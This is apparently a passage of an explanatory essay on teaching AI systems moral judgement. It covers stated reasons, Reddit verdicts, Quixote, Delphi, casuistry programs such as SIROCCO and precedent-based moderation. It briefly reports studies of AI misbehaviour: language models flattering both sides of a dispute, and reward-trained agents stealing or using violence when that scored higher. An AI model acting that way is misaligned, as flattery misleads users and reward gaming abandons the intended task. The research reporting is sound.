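Most people could state the first and third principles but not the second, according to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on moral judgement. For one of the other two, the failure rate was as low as 19%. The review also suggests that dumbfounding may be much rarer outside cases that involve disgust. Even so, a machine that learned only from people's justifications could underestimate how much intention matters to them. Their verdicts on well-chosen pairs of cases would show how much it matters, so there is good reason to collect both verdicts and reasons.

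### Whether a reason given afterwards can still be useful

Suppose the nurse hadn't thought about how long her patient had to live until a colleague asked her why she lied. Her reason then doesn't accurately describe how she decided, but it may still describe what she thinks would justify the lie. If she actually lied because she was tired, neither she nor anyone else would want a machine to learn that tired nurses should lie. When the goal is to learn which considerations she endorses, her stated reason may therefore be better evidence than the true cause.

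Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) give a condition for this defence in *Beyond Verdicts*, arguing that a justification is valuable only insofar as it expresses considerations that the person would treat as equally binding in similar cases. People can then predict how that person will respond to reasons, which helps them cooperate. If the nurse lied because the man had a day or two left and the truth could do him no good, her reason commits her to telling the truth to a patient who has six months left and a will to write. Her colleagues can hold her to that, even if she thought of the reason only when they asked.

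But people don't always meet the condition. The volunteers who defended reversed opinions also endorsed reasons, and they would presumably have endorsed the opposite ones if nobody had altered the questionnaire. McHugh and colleagues ran a second study to see whether people who objected to the siblings' act because it might cause harm applied the same reason elsewhere. Few of them stated the reason, agreed with it and applied it consistently. That study concerned one very unusual case, and people may be steadier about decisions they face every week. Still, if the nurse gave the same reason in several accounts, written years apart about different patients, that would be better evidence of a settled value than one eloquent paragraph. A later section discusses whether she also acts on it.

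### What people tell, and to whom

Accounts also follow the conventions of stories. The psychologist Dan McAdams, who studies how people narrate their lives, describes a common pattern called a redemption sequence, in which something bad leads to something good, as when an illness brings a family together or a failure teaches a lesson. He calls the reverse, in which something good turns bad, a contamination sequence.

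The retired nurse's story is a redemption sequence. Her father dies before she can reach him, she lies to a patient, and from then on she rings the family first. It may all have happened that way. But people telling this kind of story tend to choose events that changed them, and she probably told other comforting lies that taught her nothing and that no interviewer will hear about. A model trained on thousands of such stories could infer that people usually learn from what they do wrong. The story also presents the change as hers alone, although the hospice might have introduced a rule about ringing families that same year.

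People describe a quarrel differently depending on which side they were on. Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman (1990) asked people to write two true stories, one about making somebody angry and one about being angered. As offenders, they tended to describe understandable motives and an incident that was now over, but as victims they tended to describe behaviour that made no sense and damage that continued. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference can't be explained by offenders being more dishonest than victims.

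### One side of the story on Reddit

The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" has become a popular source of moral cases for AI research, and several of the datasets in the next section draw on it. Users describe a personal conflict, and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The forum appeals to researchers because most of the conflicts are everyday ones, the people involved describe them in their own words, and each comes with a verdict and usually many stated reasons.

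The people who post there are not a random sample of people who have made moral decisions. They use an English-language forum, and they are either unsure enough about what they did to ask strangers or eager for strangers to take their side. Someone with no doubts about lying to a patient has little reason to post about it, and someone deeply ashamed may not dare to. Some posts may also be invented, and voters usually can't check.

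The voters judge an account that one party wrote. The nurse might post that a dying man's son hadn't called, and that she blamed the phone line to spare the man's feelings. Many voters would probably forgive her. The son could post that nobody on the ward had told him his father was dying, and that he later found out a nurse had pretended the phones were down. Voters might side with him too. Every sentence in both posts could be true, but voters reading only the nurse's post wouldn't learn that nobody had told the son, which would change their verdict.

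Careful voters can use the forum's standard label to say they need more information. The poster may then add a detail in the comments that reverses the vote. In that case, a dataset that keeps only the original post and the final verdict would pair the verdict with a story that doesn't support it.

Language models can depend even more on who is telling the story. In *ELEPHANT*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models each side's account of the same moral conflicts, one account at a time. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A model that agrees with both the nurse and the son in this way has not judged what happened on the ward. One-sided accounts may not fully explain the result, because chatbots also tend to flatter their users.

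### Who records it, and what they have already picked out

Somebody also has to turn what people say into a record. Whoever takes the minutes of the ward discussion might write only that staff talked about honesty with dying patients. An interviewer's choice of questions determines which evenings of the nurse's career come up. Researchers who prepare cases for a machine then usually cut them further, leaving little except the facts that bear on the moral question.

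Snoswell and colleagues show how common this is in their review of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenarios, and 14 used cases from real sources (some used more than one kind). All but one asked for verdicts, but only 33 asked models to justify them. None checked whether the justification had produced the verdict, which is the question Nisbett and Wilson raised about people.

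Almost all the papers presented cases with the morally relevant features already highlighted, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging. They compare this to doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on the rest. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), which had AI agents play text adventure games, was by their count the only paper that made models extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, as the forum's more careful voters do.

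The review is about tests, but the same packaging could cause problems in training. A packaged version of the nurse's case might include only the relevant facts: a dying man asks whether his son has called, the son hasn't, and the nurse is wondering whether to lie. The ward's actual records for that evening might bury the man's question and the empty list of calls among several hundred entries about temperatures, medication, a broken lift and a late supper. Training adjusts a model to whatever separates good answers from bad ones in its examples. If every example contains a dilemma and only the relevant facts, the model gets no practice at ignoring irrelevant facts or working out whether there is a dilemma. It could learn to give excellent answers about lying to patients and still fail to notice from the ward's records that someone had been lied to.

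Large language models might also learn this skill from the many unpackaged texts they train on, but *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. It compared six leading models of the time with members of the public on tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them and saying what else one would need to know. The models generally did better than the public on short, published cases of the kind researchers normally use. On new cases, which buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several did worse than the public. A test made only of packaged cases would not have revealed this weakness, though newer models may do better.

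Human testimony is selective too, since the nurse's write-up leaves out the lift and the supper. But her selection is evidence of what a person who was there thought worth mentioning. A learner can use that evidence only if it also has a record of what she left out. Pairing her account with the ward's full log of the evening would show which few of several hundred facts she picked, and many such pairs could teach a machine something about what nurses notice. They would also teach it to overlook whatever nurses overlook or prefer not to write down.

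## Learning from stories and from cases with verdicts

AI systems in the 2010s could not have read the nurse's write-up or compared it with the ward's log, so researchers who wanted them to learn from moral accounts had to simplify the accounts first. Some reduced a story to the order of its events, and others to a sentence or two with a verdict attached.

### Turning stories into a reward

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, proposed that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them. They built a much more modest system, Quixote, which used stories about a single errand to train an agent (a program that chooses actions) in a small simulated world.

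The errand was a trip to the pharmacy. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release that shares the paper's title, imagines a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could wait in line and pay, but robbing the pharmacy is faster and cheaper, so that is what it would learn to do. Quixote's method for preventing this has six steps:

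1. People recruited online write short stories about how such an errand normally goes.
2. An earlier program from Riedl's group, Scheherazade, groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "she paid the pharmacist" and "he handed over the money" become one event. It discards sentences that fit no group.
3. Scheherazade works out which events usually come before which. The result is a plot graph, a map of the ways the errand can unfold.
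4. Quixote turns the stories that the graph allows into a tree, in which every path from the root to a tip is one complete story.
5. It matches the events in the tree to actions that the agent can take, and rewards the agent whenever an action moves it along a path.
6. The agent practises by trial and error until it finds the behaviour that earns the most reward.

The tree also stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Without it, an agent that earned points for entering a building could walk in and out forever.

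*Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes the pharmacy experiment in the most detail. The three wrote the 213 stories themselves to test the later steps without errors from the earlier ones. For each story event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it, and it lost one point for anything that didn't advance a story. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and took them home. If neither the clinic nor the doctor's office gave it a prescription, it bought weaker drugs instead.

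The researchers then asked 83 people to watch replays and say which of two agents behaved more like a human. Quixote's agent won 74 of 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home. Against an agent modelled on human players, it won 14, lost 42 and tied 35. When the clinic couldn't provide a prescription, Quixote's agent took the efficient route and went to the bank before trying the doctor, whereas people tended to finish one task before starting another.

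When Harrison and colleagues deleted single events from the tree, the agent usually still behaved acceptably. But when they deleted withdrawing money or buying either kind of drug, it stole. Buying takes one more step than stealing, and the agent loses a point for every unrewarded step, so stealing then scored higher. The agent had been paying because it earned points for doing so, not because it represented stealing as wrong.

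The same method can also teach an agent to commit a crime in the usual way. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) collected stories about a bank robbery from online workers. When they rewarded an agent only for getting the robber out with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left. They counted this as a failure because the robber in every story interacted with the teller or the police. That standard suited their aim of creating a believable video game character, but it shows that the method rewards what usually happens in a story. If most of the robbers in the stories pull out a gun, the agent earns points for pulling out a gun.

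### Goofus, Gallant and the superhero

The children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, which has appeared in the American magazine *Highlights* since 1940, supplied the approval and disapproval that Quixote's stories lacked. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so readers can tell whether an action is approved by which boy does it.

In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, and labelled 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. The better of two models without such prior training labelled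 75.4% correctly. Twenty people who tried the task scored 81.8%.

The researchers also tested whether the classifiers trained on the comic would work on other stories. They used 555 events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and 445 events from summaries of science fiction. Without further training, the best classifier was right 74.1% of the time on *Plotto*. The error rates in the paper imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done equally well. The classifier's answers did correlate with the correct ones, so some of its training transferred, but the accuracy figure overstates how much. The science fiction result is stronger. The best classifier scored 73.1%, while always giving the more common label would have scored about 62%. Further training on examples from each new source raised accuracy to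 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction.

The labels are also a problem. When workers judged whether an event in *Plotto* was acceptable, the researchers asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is different from whether it was wrong. Most people would not be surprised if a nurse told a dying man a comforting lie, but some of them would still call it wrong. The twenty people who labelled the comic strip followed the same instructions, which may be one reason they did worse than the machine.

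In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used the classifier to steer agents through three simulated worlds. In one version, they multiplied the agent's task reward by the difference between the classifier's confidence that the action was acceptable and its confidence that the action was unacceptable. In another, called policy shaping, they left the reward unchanged and used the same difference to re-rank the available actions before the agent chose one.

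In one world, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. The superhero could do this quickly by beating an informant and shooting the robber, or slowly by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent trained on the task reward alone took the violent route. Agents with the multiplied reward almost always took the peaceful route, and the agent with re-ranked actions took it more than half the time.

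In another world, the agent played a post office clerk who had to stamp forms and lost points whenever it stopped to help a customer. The agents with the multiplied reward hardly ever helped, probably because helping earned no task reward, and zero multiplied by any confidence is still zero. The agent with re-ranked actions helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score.

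These agents' better conduct depended on an unreliable classifier. Members of the public had written three descriptions of each action, and with one of the three sets the superhero mixed peaceful and violent actions. On average, the classifier rated annoying teammates, making fun of others and shooting the robbers as more likely acceptable than unacceptable, and walking north, south, east or west as more likely unacceptable. It had been trained on sentences about children's manners, and may have responded to the wording of the descriptions as much as to the actions themselves.

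### Do stories carry a culture's tacit values?

Riedl and Harrison's hypothesis concerned values that a culture holds without stating them, but the experiments that followed tested easier cases. The researchers wrote the pharmacy stories to describe an errand step by step. The comic strip teaches manners to children who may not have learned them yet, so its values are about as explicit as a story's can be. Frazier and colleagues chose it because writers of ordinary stories rarely spell out norms they assume readers already know. That is a good reason to think that ordinary fiction depends on tacit values, but also to expect that a small classifier would miss them.

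People can find it hard to name the value in a story even when it was written to teach one. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (*Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, 2022) asked people which of 13 principles, such as politeness, caution or cleanliness, panels of *Goofus & Gallant* illustrated. People who read descriptions of 13 panels picked the expected principle first only 13.9% of the time, against 7.7% for guessing. None of the 25 answers for the cleanliness panel put cleanliness first. A model trained on 617 labelled panels reached 32.3%, though it had the advantage of information about whether the principle had been followed or broken.

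The expected answers were uncertain. Other members of the public had described the principles in their own words, and the researchers had sorted these descriptions into categories, so one person might call a principle "cooperation" and another might call it "assistiveness". Even so, people did far better at telling Goofus from Gallant than at saying what Goofus had done wrong. This result fits the idea that stories contain values that readers recognise but can't easily state, but it doesn't show that the machine had learned those values, because the machine could have learned the labels from associated words.

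Frazier and colleagues say that their classifier models American norms. They suggest retraining it on stories from other cultures, but few cultures are likely to have a comic strip like the one they used, in which one boy always does the right thing.

### Collections of cases and verdicts

From 2020, several research groups collected verdicts directly and in much larger numbers. Four of the collections went on to train Delphi, the best-known system of this kind, and each would have treated the nurse differently:

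- *Social Chemistry 101*, by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, contains about 292,000 "rules of thumb" that paid workers wrote about everyday situations. One worker might write that it is wrong to lie to patients and another that it is kind to comfort the dying, and the collection could include both.
- *Scruples*, by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, contains 32,000 anecdotes from "Am I the Asshole" and keeps the number of votes for each verdict. It would show whether the nurse had divided the forum, but not what the dying man's son would have added.
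- *Moral Stories*, by Denis Emelin and colleagues, contains 12,000 short stories that workers wrote to a fixed plan. Each has a norm, a situation and an intention, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. The nurse would gain an imaginary counterpart who told the truth.
- *ETHICS*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Its makers left out cases on which people disagreed, so hers might not have got in.

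*Scruples* is the only one of these collections that consists mainly of events people say happened to them. Paid workers wrote most of the rest, often in a single sentence. The collections record what people say they approve of, but they contain few decisions whose consequences anyone had to face.

### Delphi

Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle combined the four collections with a fifth, of social media posts that people had marked for offensiveness. The resulting Commonsense Norm Bank has 1.7 million examples of people's judgements. To build Delphi, they took T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable parameters, and trained it first on questions that require common sense and then on the Norm Bank. They deliberately gave Delphi no general principles, as Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır explain in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). A user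 could describe any situation, and Delphi would classify it as good, bad or discretionary and add a short comment.

The first paper on Delphi reported that human judges accepted about 92% of its answers, compared with 52% for GPT-3, a much larger general model from OpenAI that had received no examples of the task. However, the test cases came from the same collections as the training data. Within days of Delphi's release in October 2021, people found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". It also gave racist and sexist answers, which its makers tried to prevent with software updates.

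The genocide answer shows how Delphi could fail. In millions of everyday remarks, making everybody happy counts in an act's favor. A system that has learned how much such phrases usually raise or lower the verdict can add them up wrongly when the act is monstrous, because hardly anyone writes down that happiness doesn't excuse genocide. Delphi also had trouble with ordinary logic. Fraser and colleagues found that it almost always agreed with statements of the form "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently because it treated "sometimes" as part of "always", while a person would usually take it to mean "sometimes but not always".

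Fraser and colleagues adapted several psychological questionnaires to find out what principles Delphi had picked up. Its answers put personal rights and freedoms above religious purity and the demands of community. Among five moral concerns, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. One would expect roughly these answers from young, English-speaking North Americans, who were probably over-represented among the workers who supplied the judgements. Delphi had thus acquired a recognisable outlook from individual cases without anyone choosing it.

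Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in a response soon after the release. They argued that morality is too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn as a task of this kind, and that an average of many people's judgements tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, which doesn't make it correct. They also argued that a system without agency can't be held accountable for its verdicts.

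The objection to averaging is logical as well as political. Suppose three raters consider the nurse's remark about the phone line. Ann calls it wrong because she thinks it was a lie and that lying to a patient is always wrong. Ben thinks it was a lie but that some lies are acceptable, including this one. Cara thinks lying to a patient is always wrong, but she finds the remark acceptable because it was vague and not quite a lie. Each rater is consistent, but majorities of two to one hold that the remark was a lie, that lying to a patient is always wrong, and that the remark was acceptable. A machine that learns the majority answer to each question therefore learns a contradictory set of answers that none of the raters holds.

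Delphi's makers replied that it was a research demonstration and not a source of moral advice, and they changed the website to say so. They also listed open problems, including which principles such systems absorb in training. They argued more broadly that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so leaving them without moral training is not neutral. This answers the objection that nobody should attempt such training, but not the objection about averaging.

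The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, makes more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and it acknowledges limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, it also suggests combining judgements about particular cases with general principles that can correct them, rather than learning from cases alone. By then Delphi was mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose models could answer the same questions without a dedicated moral training set.

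### When models had already read the cases

A large language model begins with pretraining, which adjusts it to give a higher probability to each word that actually comes next in an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to mark the text as moral. But suppose the text tells the nurse's story and continues, "Her colleague said she shouldn't have". A model that gives "lied" a higher probability than "telephoned" will predict the next word better, and to do this reliably over millions of stories, it needs to learn what people tend to object to. Pretraining text includes novels, advice columns, court judgments, sermons, works of philosophy and many internet arguments. These present conduct along with the reactions, excuses and second thoughts that the verdict collections leave out.

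Signs of this appeared before Delphi's makers had finished it. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Patrick Schramowski and others, who found a direction in the internal representations of models such as BERT and GPT-3 along which phrases people consider acceptable lie towards one end and unacceptable ones towards the other. BERT's success with *Goofus & Gallant* may have the same explanation. Fewer than 700 sentences is very little material for learning manners, but it may be enough to show a model which part of what it has already learned the task requires.

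This comes closer to Riedl and Harrison's hypothesis than their own experiments did, because ordinary stories can reveal a norm through how characters react when somebody breaks it. But a pretrained model learns to continue text written by both liars and bigots and their critics. Developers then train it further to favour some kinds of answer, often with the preference labels described earlier. A chatbot's verdict on the nurse therefore reflects both the written record and the developer's choices, and readers can't tell from the verdict alone how much each contributed.

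In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure readers' impressions, which fluent prose improves. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that models often changed their recommendation when the same dilemma was reworded to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". People's recommendations changed much less. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so neither result shows how well the systems of 2026 perform.

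By 2026, the harder question was why a model gives the answers it does. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Haas and her colleagues worry that a model may give the right answer by imitating moral reasoning from its training data. This is also a practical problem for the verdict collections, which have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on the test cases and their answers.

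A tester could try to tell the two apart by changing the nurse's case. If the patient had said that morning that he wanted the truth about his son, however painful, the lie would be much harder to justify, and a competent judge should notice. If the remark had been about a broken computer instead of a bad phone line, the verdict should stay the same. A model that had merely matched the story to familiar ones about white lies might miss the first change or react to the second. Failing a few such tests would be evidence of mere matching, but passing them wouldn't rule it out, since the model could have met similar variations before.

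Imitation may not always be a fault. People also learn manners by copying, and a care home might reasonably prefer a chatbot that reliably imitates good nurses to one that reasons for itself and is sometimes wrong. The worry about imitation matters most in cases unlike anything in the record, where there is nobody to imitate and few verdicts exist.

A larger record isn't necessarily more representative. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier GPT model questions from an international survey of values. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.70. Training on more languages may help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will distinguish between the values expressed in them. Fraser and colleagues cite 2022 research on multilingual models that left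 it unclear whether the norms the models had absorbed differed significantly between languages, so a model that answers in fluent Hindi could still be judging the nurse by American standards.

### What a verdict adds to the other evidence

A verdict supplies something that a preference label lacks, which is a fixed point. Suppose people call a reply acceptable with probability

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r − t)))

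where r is the reply's score, β again measures how reliable the judges are, and t is the threshold at which they are evenly divided. Take β = 1 and two replies to the dying man, A and B, with A scoring one point higher. Comparisons reveal only that gap. If A is two points above the threshold and B one point above, 88% of people will call A acceptable and 73% will say the same of B. If A is one point below and B two points below, the figures are 27% and 12%. A chatbot that has only comparisons to go on may learn to pick the better of two disgraceful replies when it ought to offer neither.

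On the other hand, verdicts don't show how people rank replies that are all acceptable or all unacceptable. Everyone might agree that telling the man the truth and offering to ring his son are both acceptable, while most would much rather the nurse offered to ring. That preference would show up in a comparison of the two replies but not in the verdicts.

Demonstrations seldom show what people refuse to do. A log of a good nurse's career might contain no cruel remarks, but a learner can't tell from it whether she thought them wrong or never had occasion to make one. People can give a verdict on a cruel remark that nobody has made. But a verdict against the remark doesn't show the learner what to do instead or give it practice in doing it. A learner that knew only that a nurse shouldn't have lied to a patient still wouldn't know what to say, whereas a recording of a colleague handling the same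 question well would give it words, timing and a tone of voice.

A verdict also depends on how someone describes the act. "She lied to a patient about his son" and "She comforted a dying man" can both be true of the same remark, but a machine trained on verdicts may reach a different verdict on each. A demonstration at least begins with the patient, his question and the empty list of calls, before anyone has described the reply as a lie or a comfort.

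## Reasoning from past cases and their written justifications

Comparing a new case with old ones can limit how much its description sways the judgment. A reader told that "she comforted a dying man" has less reason to assume she acted well after learning of an earlier case in which somebody comforted a dying patient with a lie and a committee explained why that was wrong. Lawyers and theologians have reasoned this way for centuries, and modern ethics committees often do too. A machine can learn more from their written decisions than from a list of verdicts, because the decisions usually include reasons and often refer to earlier ones.

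### Casuistry

Casuistry is the practice of answering a moral question by examining the circumstances of the case and comparing it with other cases. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Feng, Chen and colleagues trace the name to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries. They note that later scholars rejected the practice as open to manipulation, since a clever enough casuist could find a precedent to excuse almost anything.

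The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to rescue casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In the 1970s, both had worked with an American commission on research with human subjects. Its members often agreed about which experiments were acceptable but gave quite different reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of their judgement in a clear case than of any theory that might explain it.

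On their account, a casuist starts from paradigms, cases so clear that hardly anyone disputes them. A nurse who hides a dosing error by telling the patient he imagined the second pill has plainly done wrong. Few people would object if she told a delirious patient that the men he saw on the ceiling had gone. The casuist then asks which paradigm the new case resembles more, and whether the differences matter. A general rule such as "don't lie to patients" holds by default, but unusual circumstances can override it, and a hard case can change how people understand it. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons depend on hidden principles, but a programmer can try to imitate the comparisons without settling the dispute.

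### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Truth-Teller was the first program to try this approach on dilemmas like the nurse's. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes the program, which compares pairs of cases about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley wanted to find out whether philosophers' accounts of casuistry in medical ethics could help them design such a program. They thought a good reasoner has to use general knowledge about reasons and principles while paying attention to the details of each case.

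Truth-Teller worked on two cases at a time. To find relevant cases among hundreds, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley needed a large written record. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had one. Its Board of Ethical Review, created in 1954, gives opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The society's president appoints the board's seven licensed members, and the board has published more than 650 opinions.

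In an opinion, NSPE's board sets out the facts, asks one or more questions and discusses them. One recent case involved an engineer who had used AI to write a report and to draft design documents. The board asked separately whether using AI for the report was ethical, given that the engineer had checked it thoroughly; whether using it for the design documents was ethical, given only a high-level review; and whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI use. A single verdict on the engineer would not have distinguished between these questions.

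The board also cites its own past decisions. An opinion reprinted in EZ-pdh's training course *Ethics for Professional Engineers* discusses Case 82-5. In that case, an engineer at a large defence company reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected the reports. The board ruled that he had no duty to keep pursuing the matter or to go to the authorities, though he had a right to do so as a matter of personal conscience. It noted that the case involved wasted public money and no danger to public health or safety.

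Case 82-5 helps show what a duty to protect the public requires of an engineer. Nobody has managed to write down conditions that would let a computer deduce whether that duty applies to any given set of facts. After studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions, McLaren and Ashley proposed in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* that the explanations in those opinions define principles extensionally, by pointing to instances, rather than intensionally, by giving conditions that something must meet. Each time the board ties a principle to particular facts, it adds an instance, and the collection gradually gives the principle its meaning.

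They built SIROCCO to use these links. The name stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes, and "operationalized" refers to the way the board makes a principle usable by tying it to facts. The program works in five steps:

1. A person rewrites the new case as a list of events in order of time, using a limited vocabulary designed for ethics cases.
2. SIROCCO quickly searches its library for decided cases that contain many of the same kinds of event.
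3. It compares the best matches more closely, checking whether the events also line up in order and in who did what to whom.
4. It looks up which facts in those cases the board had linked to which parts of the code, and to which earlier cases.
5. It suggests the parts of the code and the past cases that may bear on the new one.

Suppose an engineer tells her employer that a contractor is inflating its bills, the employer ignores her, and she wonders whether to tell a newspaper. SIROCCO could match her report and its rejection to the same events in Case 82-5. She would then have to decide whether the absence of physical danger settles her case too. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) explains that the program gives no verdict and was meant to help engineers and students with their analysis.

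In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) tested whether the links mattered by comparing SIROCCO with a version that couldn't use them. The full program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem than either the limited version or a program that searched the full text of the opinions. This supports the idea that the board's explanations contain information that the bare facts and the wording don't supply, although it doesn't show that people who used SIROCCO made better decisions.

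People also made many of the moral judgments before the program ran. Whoever encoded a case had to decide which events to list, so SIROCCO never had to search hundreds of entries in a ward's log, for example, and detect that a nurse had lied to someone.

*MedEthEx* (Anderson, 2006) describes a prototype adviser for health workers that uses machine learning to extract a principle from cases in which duties conflict, and then applies the principle to new cases. Once it has the principle, such a program no longer needs the cases, whereas SIROCCO always depends on them. Rauch's doctoral thesis at Drexel University, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, also keeps the cases, and gives a method for turning published ethics opinions into structured records that people and programs can search. Evaluators trained in engineering found all five of its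 ways of presenting a case helpful.

### Precedents for language models

Language models can read a case in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate it into a special vocabulary first. Feng, Chen and colleagues planned a library of cases, about what an AI system should say, that relies on this ability. They meant the library to complement Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives training feedback by applying a written list of principles.

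The researchers started with legal advice and collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who considered five kinds of reply, including a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts and a follow-up question. The experts explained what their choice of reply depended on. For the game company, it mattered where the company operated, what kind of data it collected and whether any players were children.

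GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question by changing one of these factors at a time. In one variation the advertisers collected no data, and in another they collected data and shared it with the company. The plan is for members of the public to rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be, and to correct any variation that makes no sense.

The finished library would therefore mix several kinds of evidence. The experts' factors are stated reasons and the public's ratings are verdicts, but a language model invented many of the cases. The subject is also narrower than the nurse's, because the experts judged what a chatbot may tell a stranger and didn't report their own decisions. Feng and colleagues describe a process and give examples, but they don't test whether the library improves a model's behaviour.

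*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a version of the idea on two tasks, deciding whether a Reddit forum should keep or remove a comment and rating how toxic a post was on a scale from 1 to 5. A program first finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one, using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. A person or a language model then marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable. Finally, the program adopts the most common decision among the precedents. If there is a tie, it adopts the decision from the closest of the tied cases.

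They compared this with judging from written rules. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of rules.

| Whose decisions the judge had to match | People judging | GPT-4 Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of a forum on video games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of a forum on the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of "Am I the Asshole" | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
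| People who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains, but the human samples were small. Each participant judged a batch of ten cases, and the coronavirus result for people comes from a single batch. The toxicity comparison also favoured precedents, because the judges for both groups used the same list of rules, while the precedents were each group's own past ratings. Rules written for one group might have done better.

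Accuracy here means agreement with what the moderators had done, or with the group's average rating. A method that copies a community's past decisions should do well by that standard, whether or not the decisions were good.

After choosing precedents, participants also made their own decisions freely. In four of the five groups, those free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from rules. The gain appeared only when the program worked out the decision from the chosen precedents. Participants may have been better at recognising a similar case than at setting aside their own opinions. "Am I the Asshole" was again the exception, with free decisions 20 points more accurate than decisions from rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators were tolerant.

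Despite its legal vocabulary, Chen and Zhang's method is closer to looking up old verdicts than to reading case law. To save labour, they asked only whether a past case was a good precedent, not why, and the past decisions came without reasons. The method therefore lacks the explanations that gave SIROCCO its advantage, but it still outperformed the written rules in four of five groups.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a broader argument, made by some researchers, that cases are a better foundation for alignment than either preference labels or the principles of Constitutional AI. People who would never agree on a principle may still agree about a case, and the pattern in many such agreements could guide a model in more detail than principles chosen by an AI company. The paper traces this approach mainly to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. The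 paper's author has since begun working with these researchers to improve their method.

The argument is a partial answer to the problem of contradictory majorities. Ann, Ben and Cara, the three raters who disagreed about the nurse, would vote only on her remark, not on whether lying to patients is always wrong. But the contradiction could return if someone tried to derive a general rule from their votes on several cases.

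A developer could train a model on judicial opinions or let it look them up in a library when a case comes up. Pretraining data for general-purpose models already includes court judgments, but nobody can easily tell which judgment influenced a particular answer. A model that uses a library can list the precedents it consulted, and a person can check them. As Feng and colleagues point out, the library also works with different models. If a higher court reverses a decision, an editor can remove it from the library, which is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

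### Two precedents for the nurse

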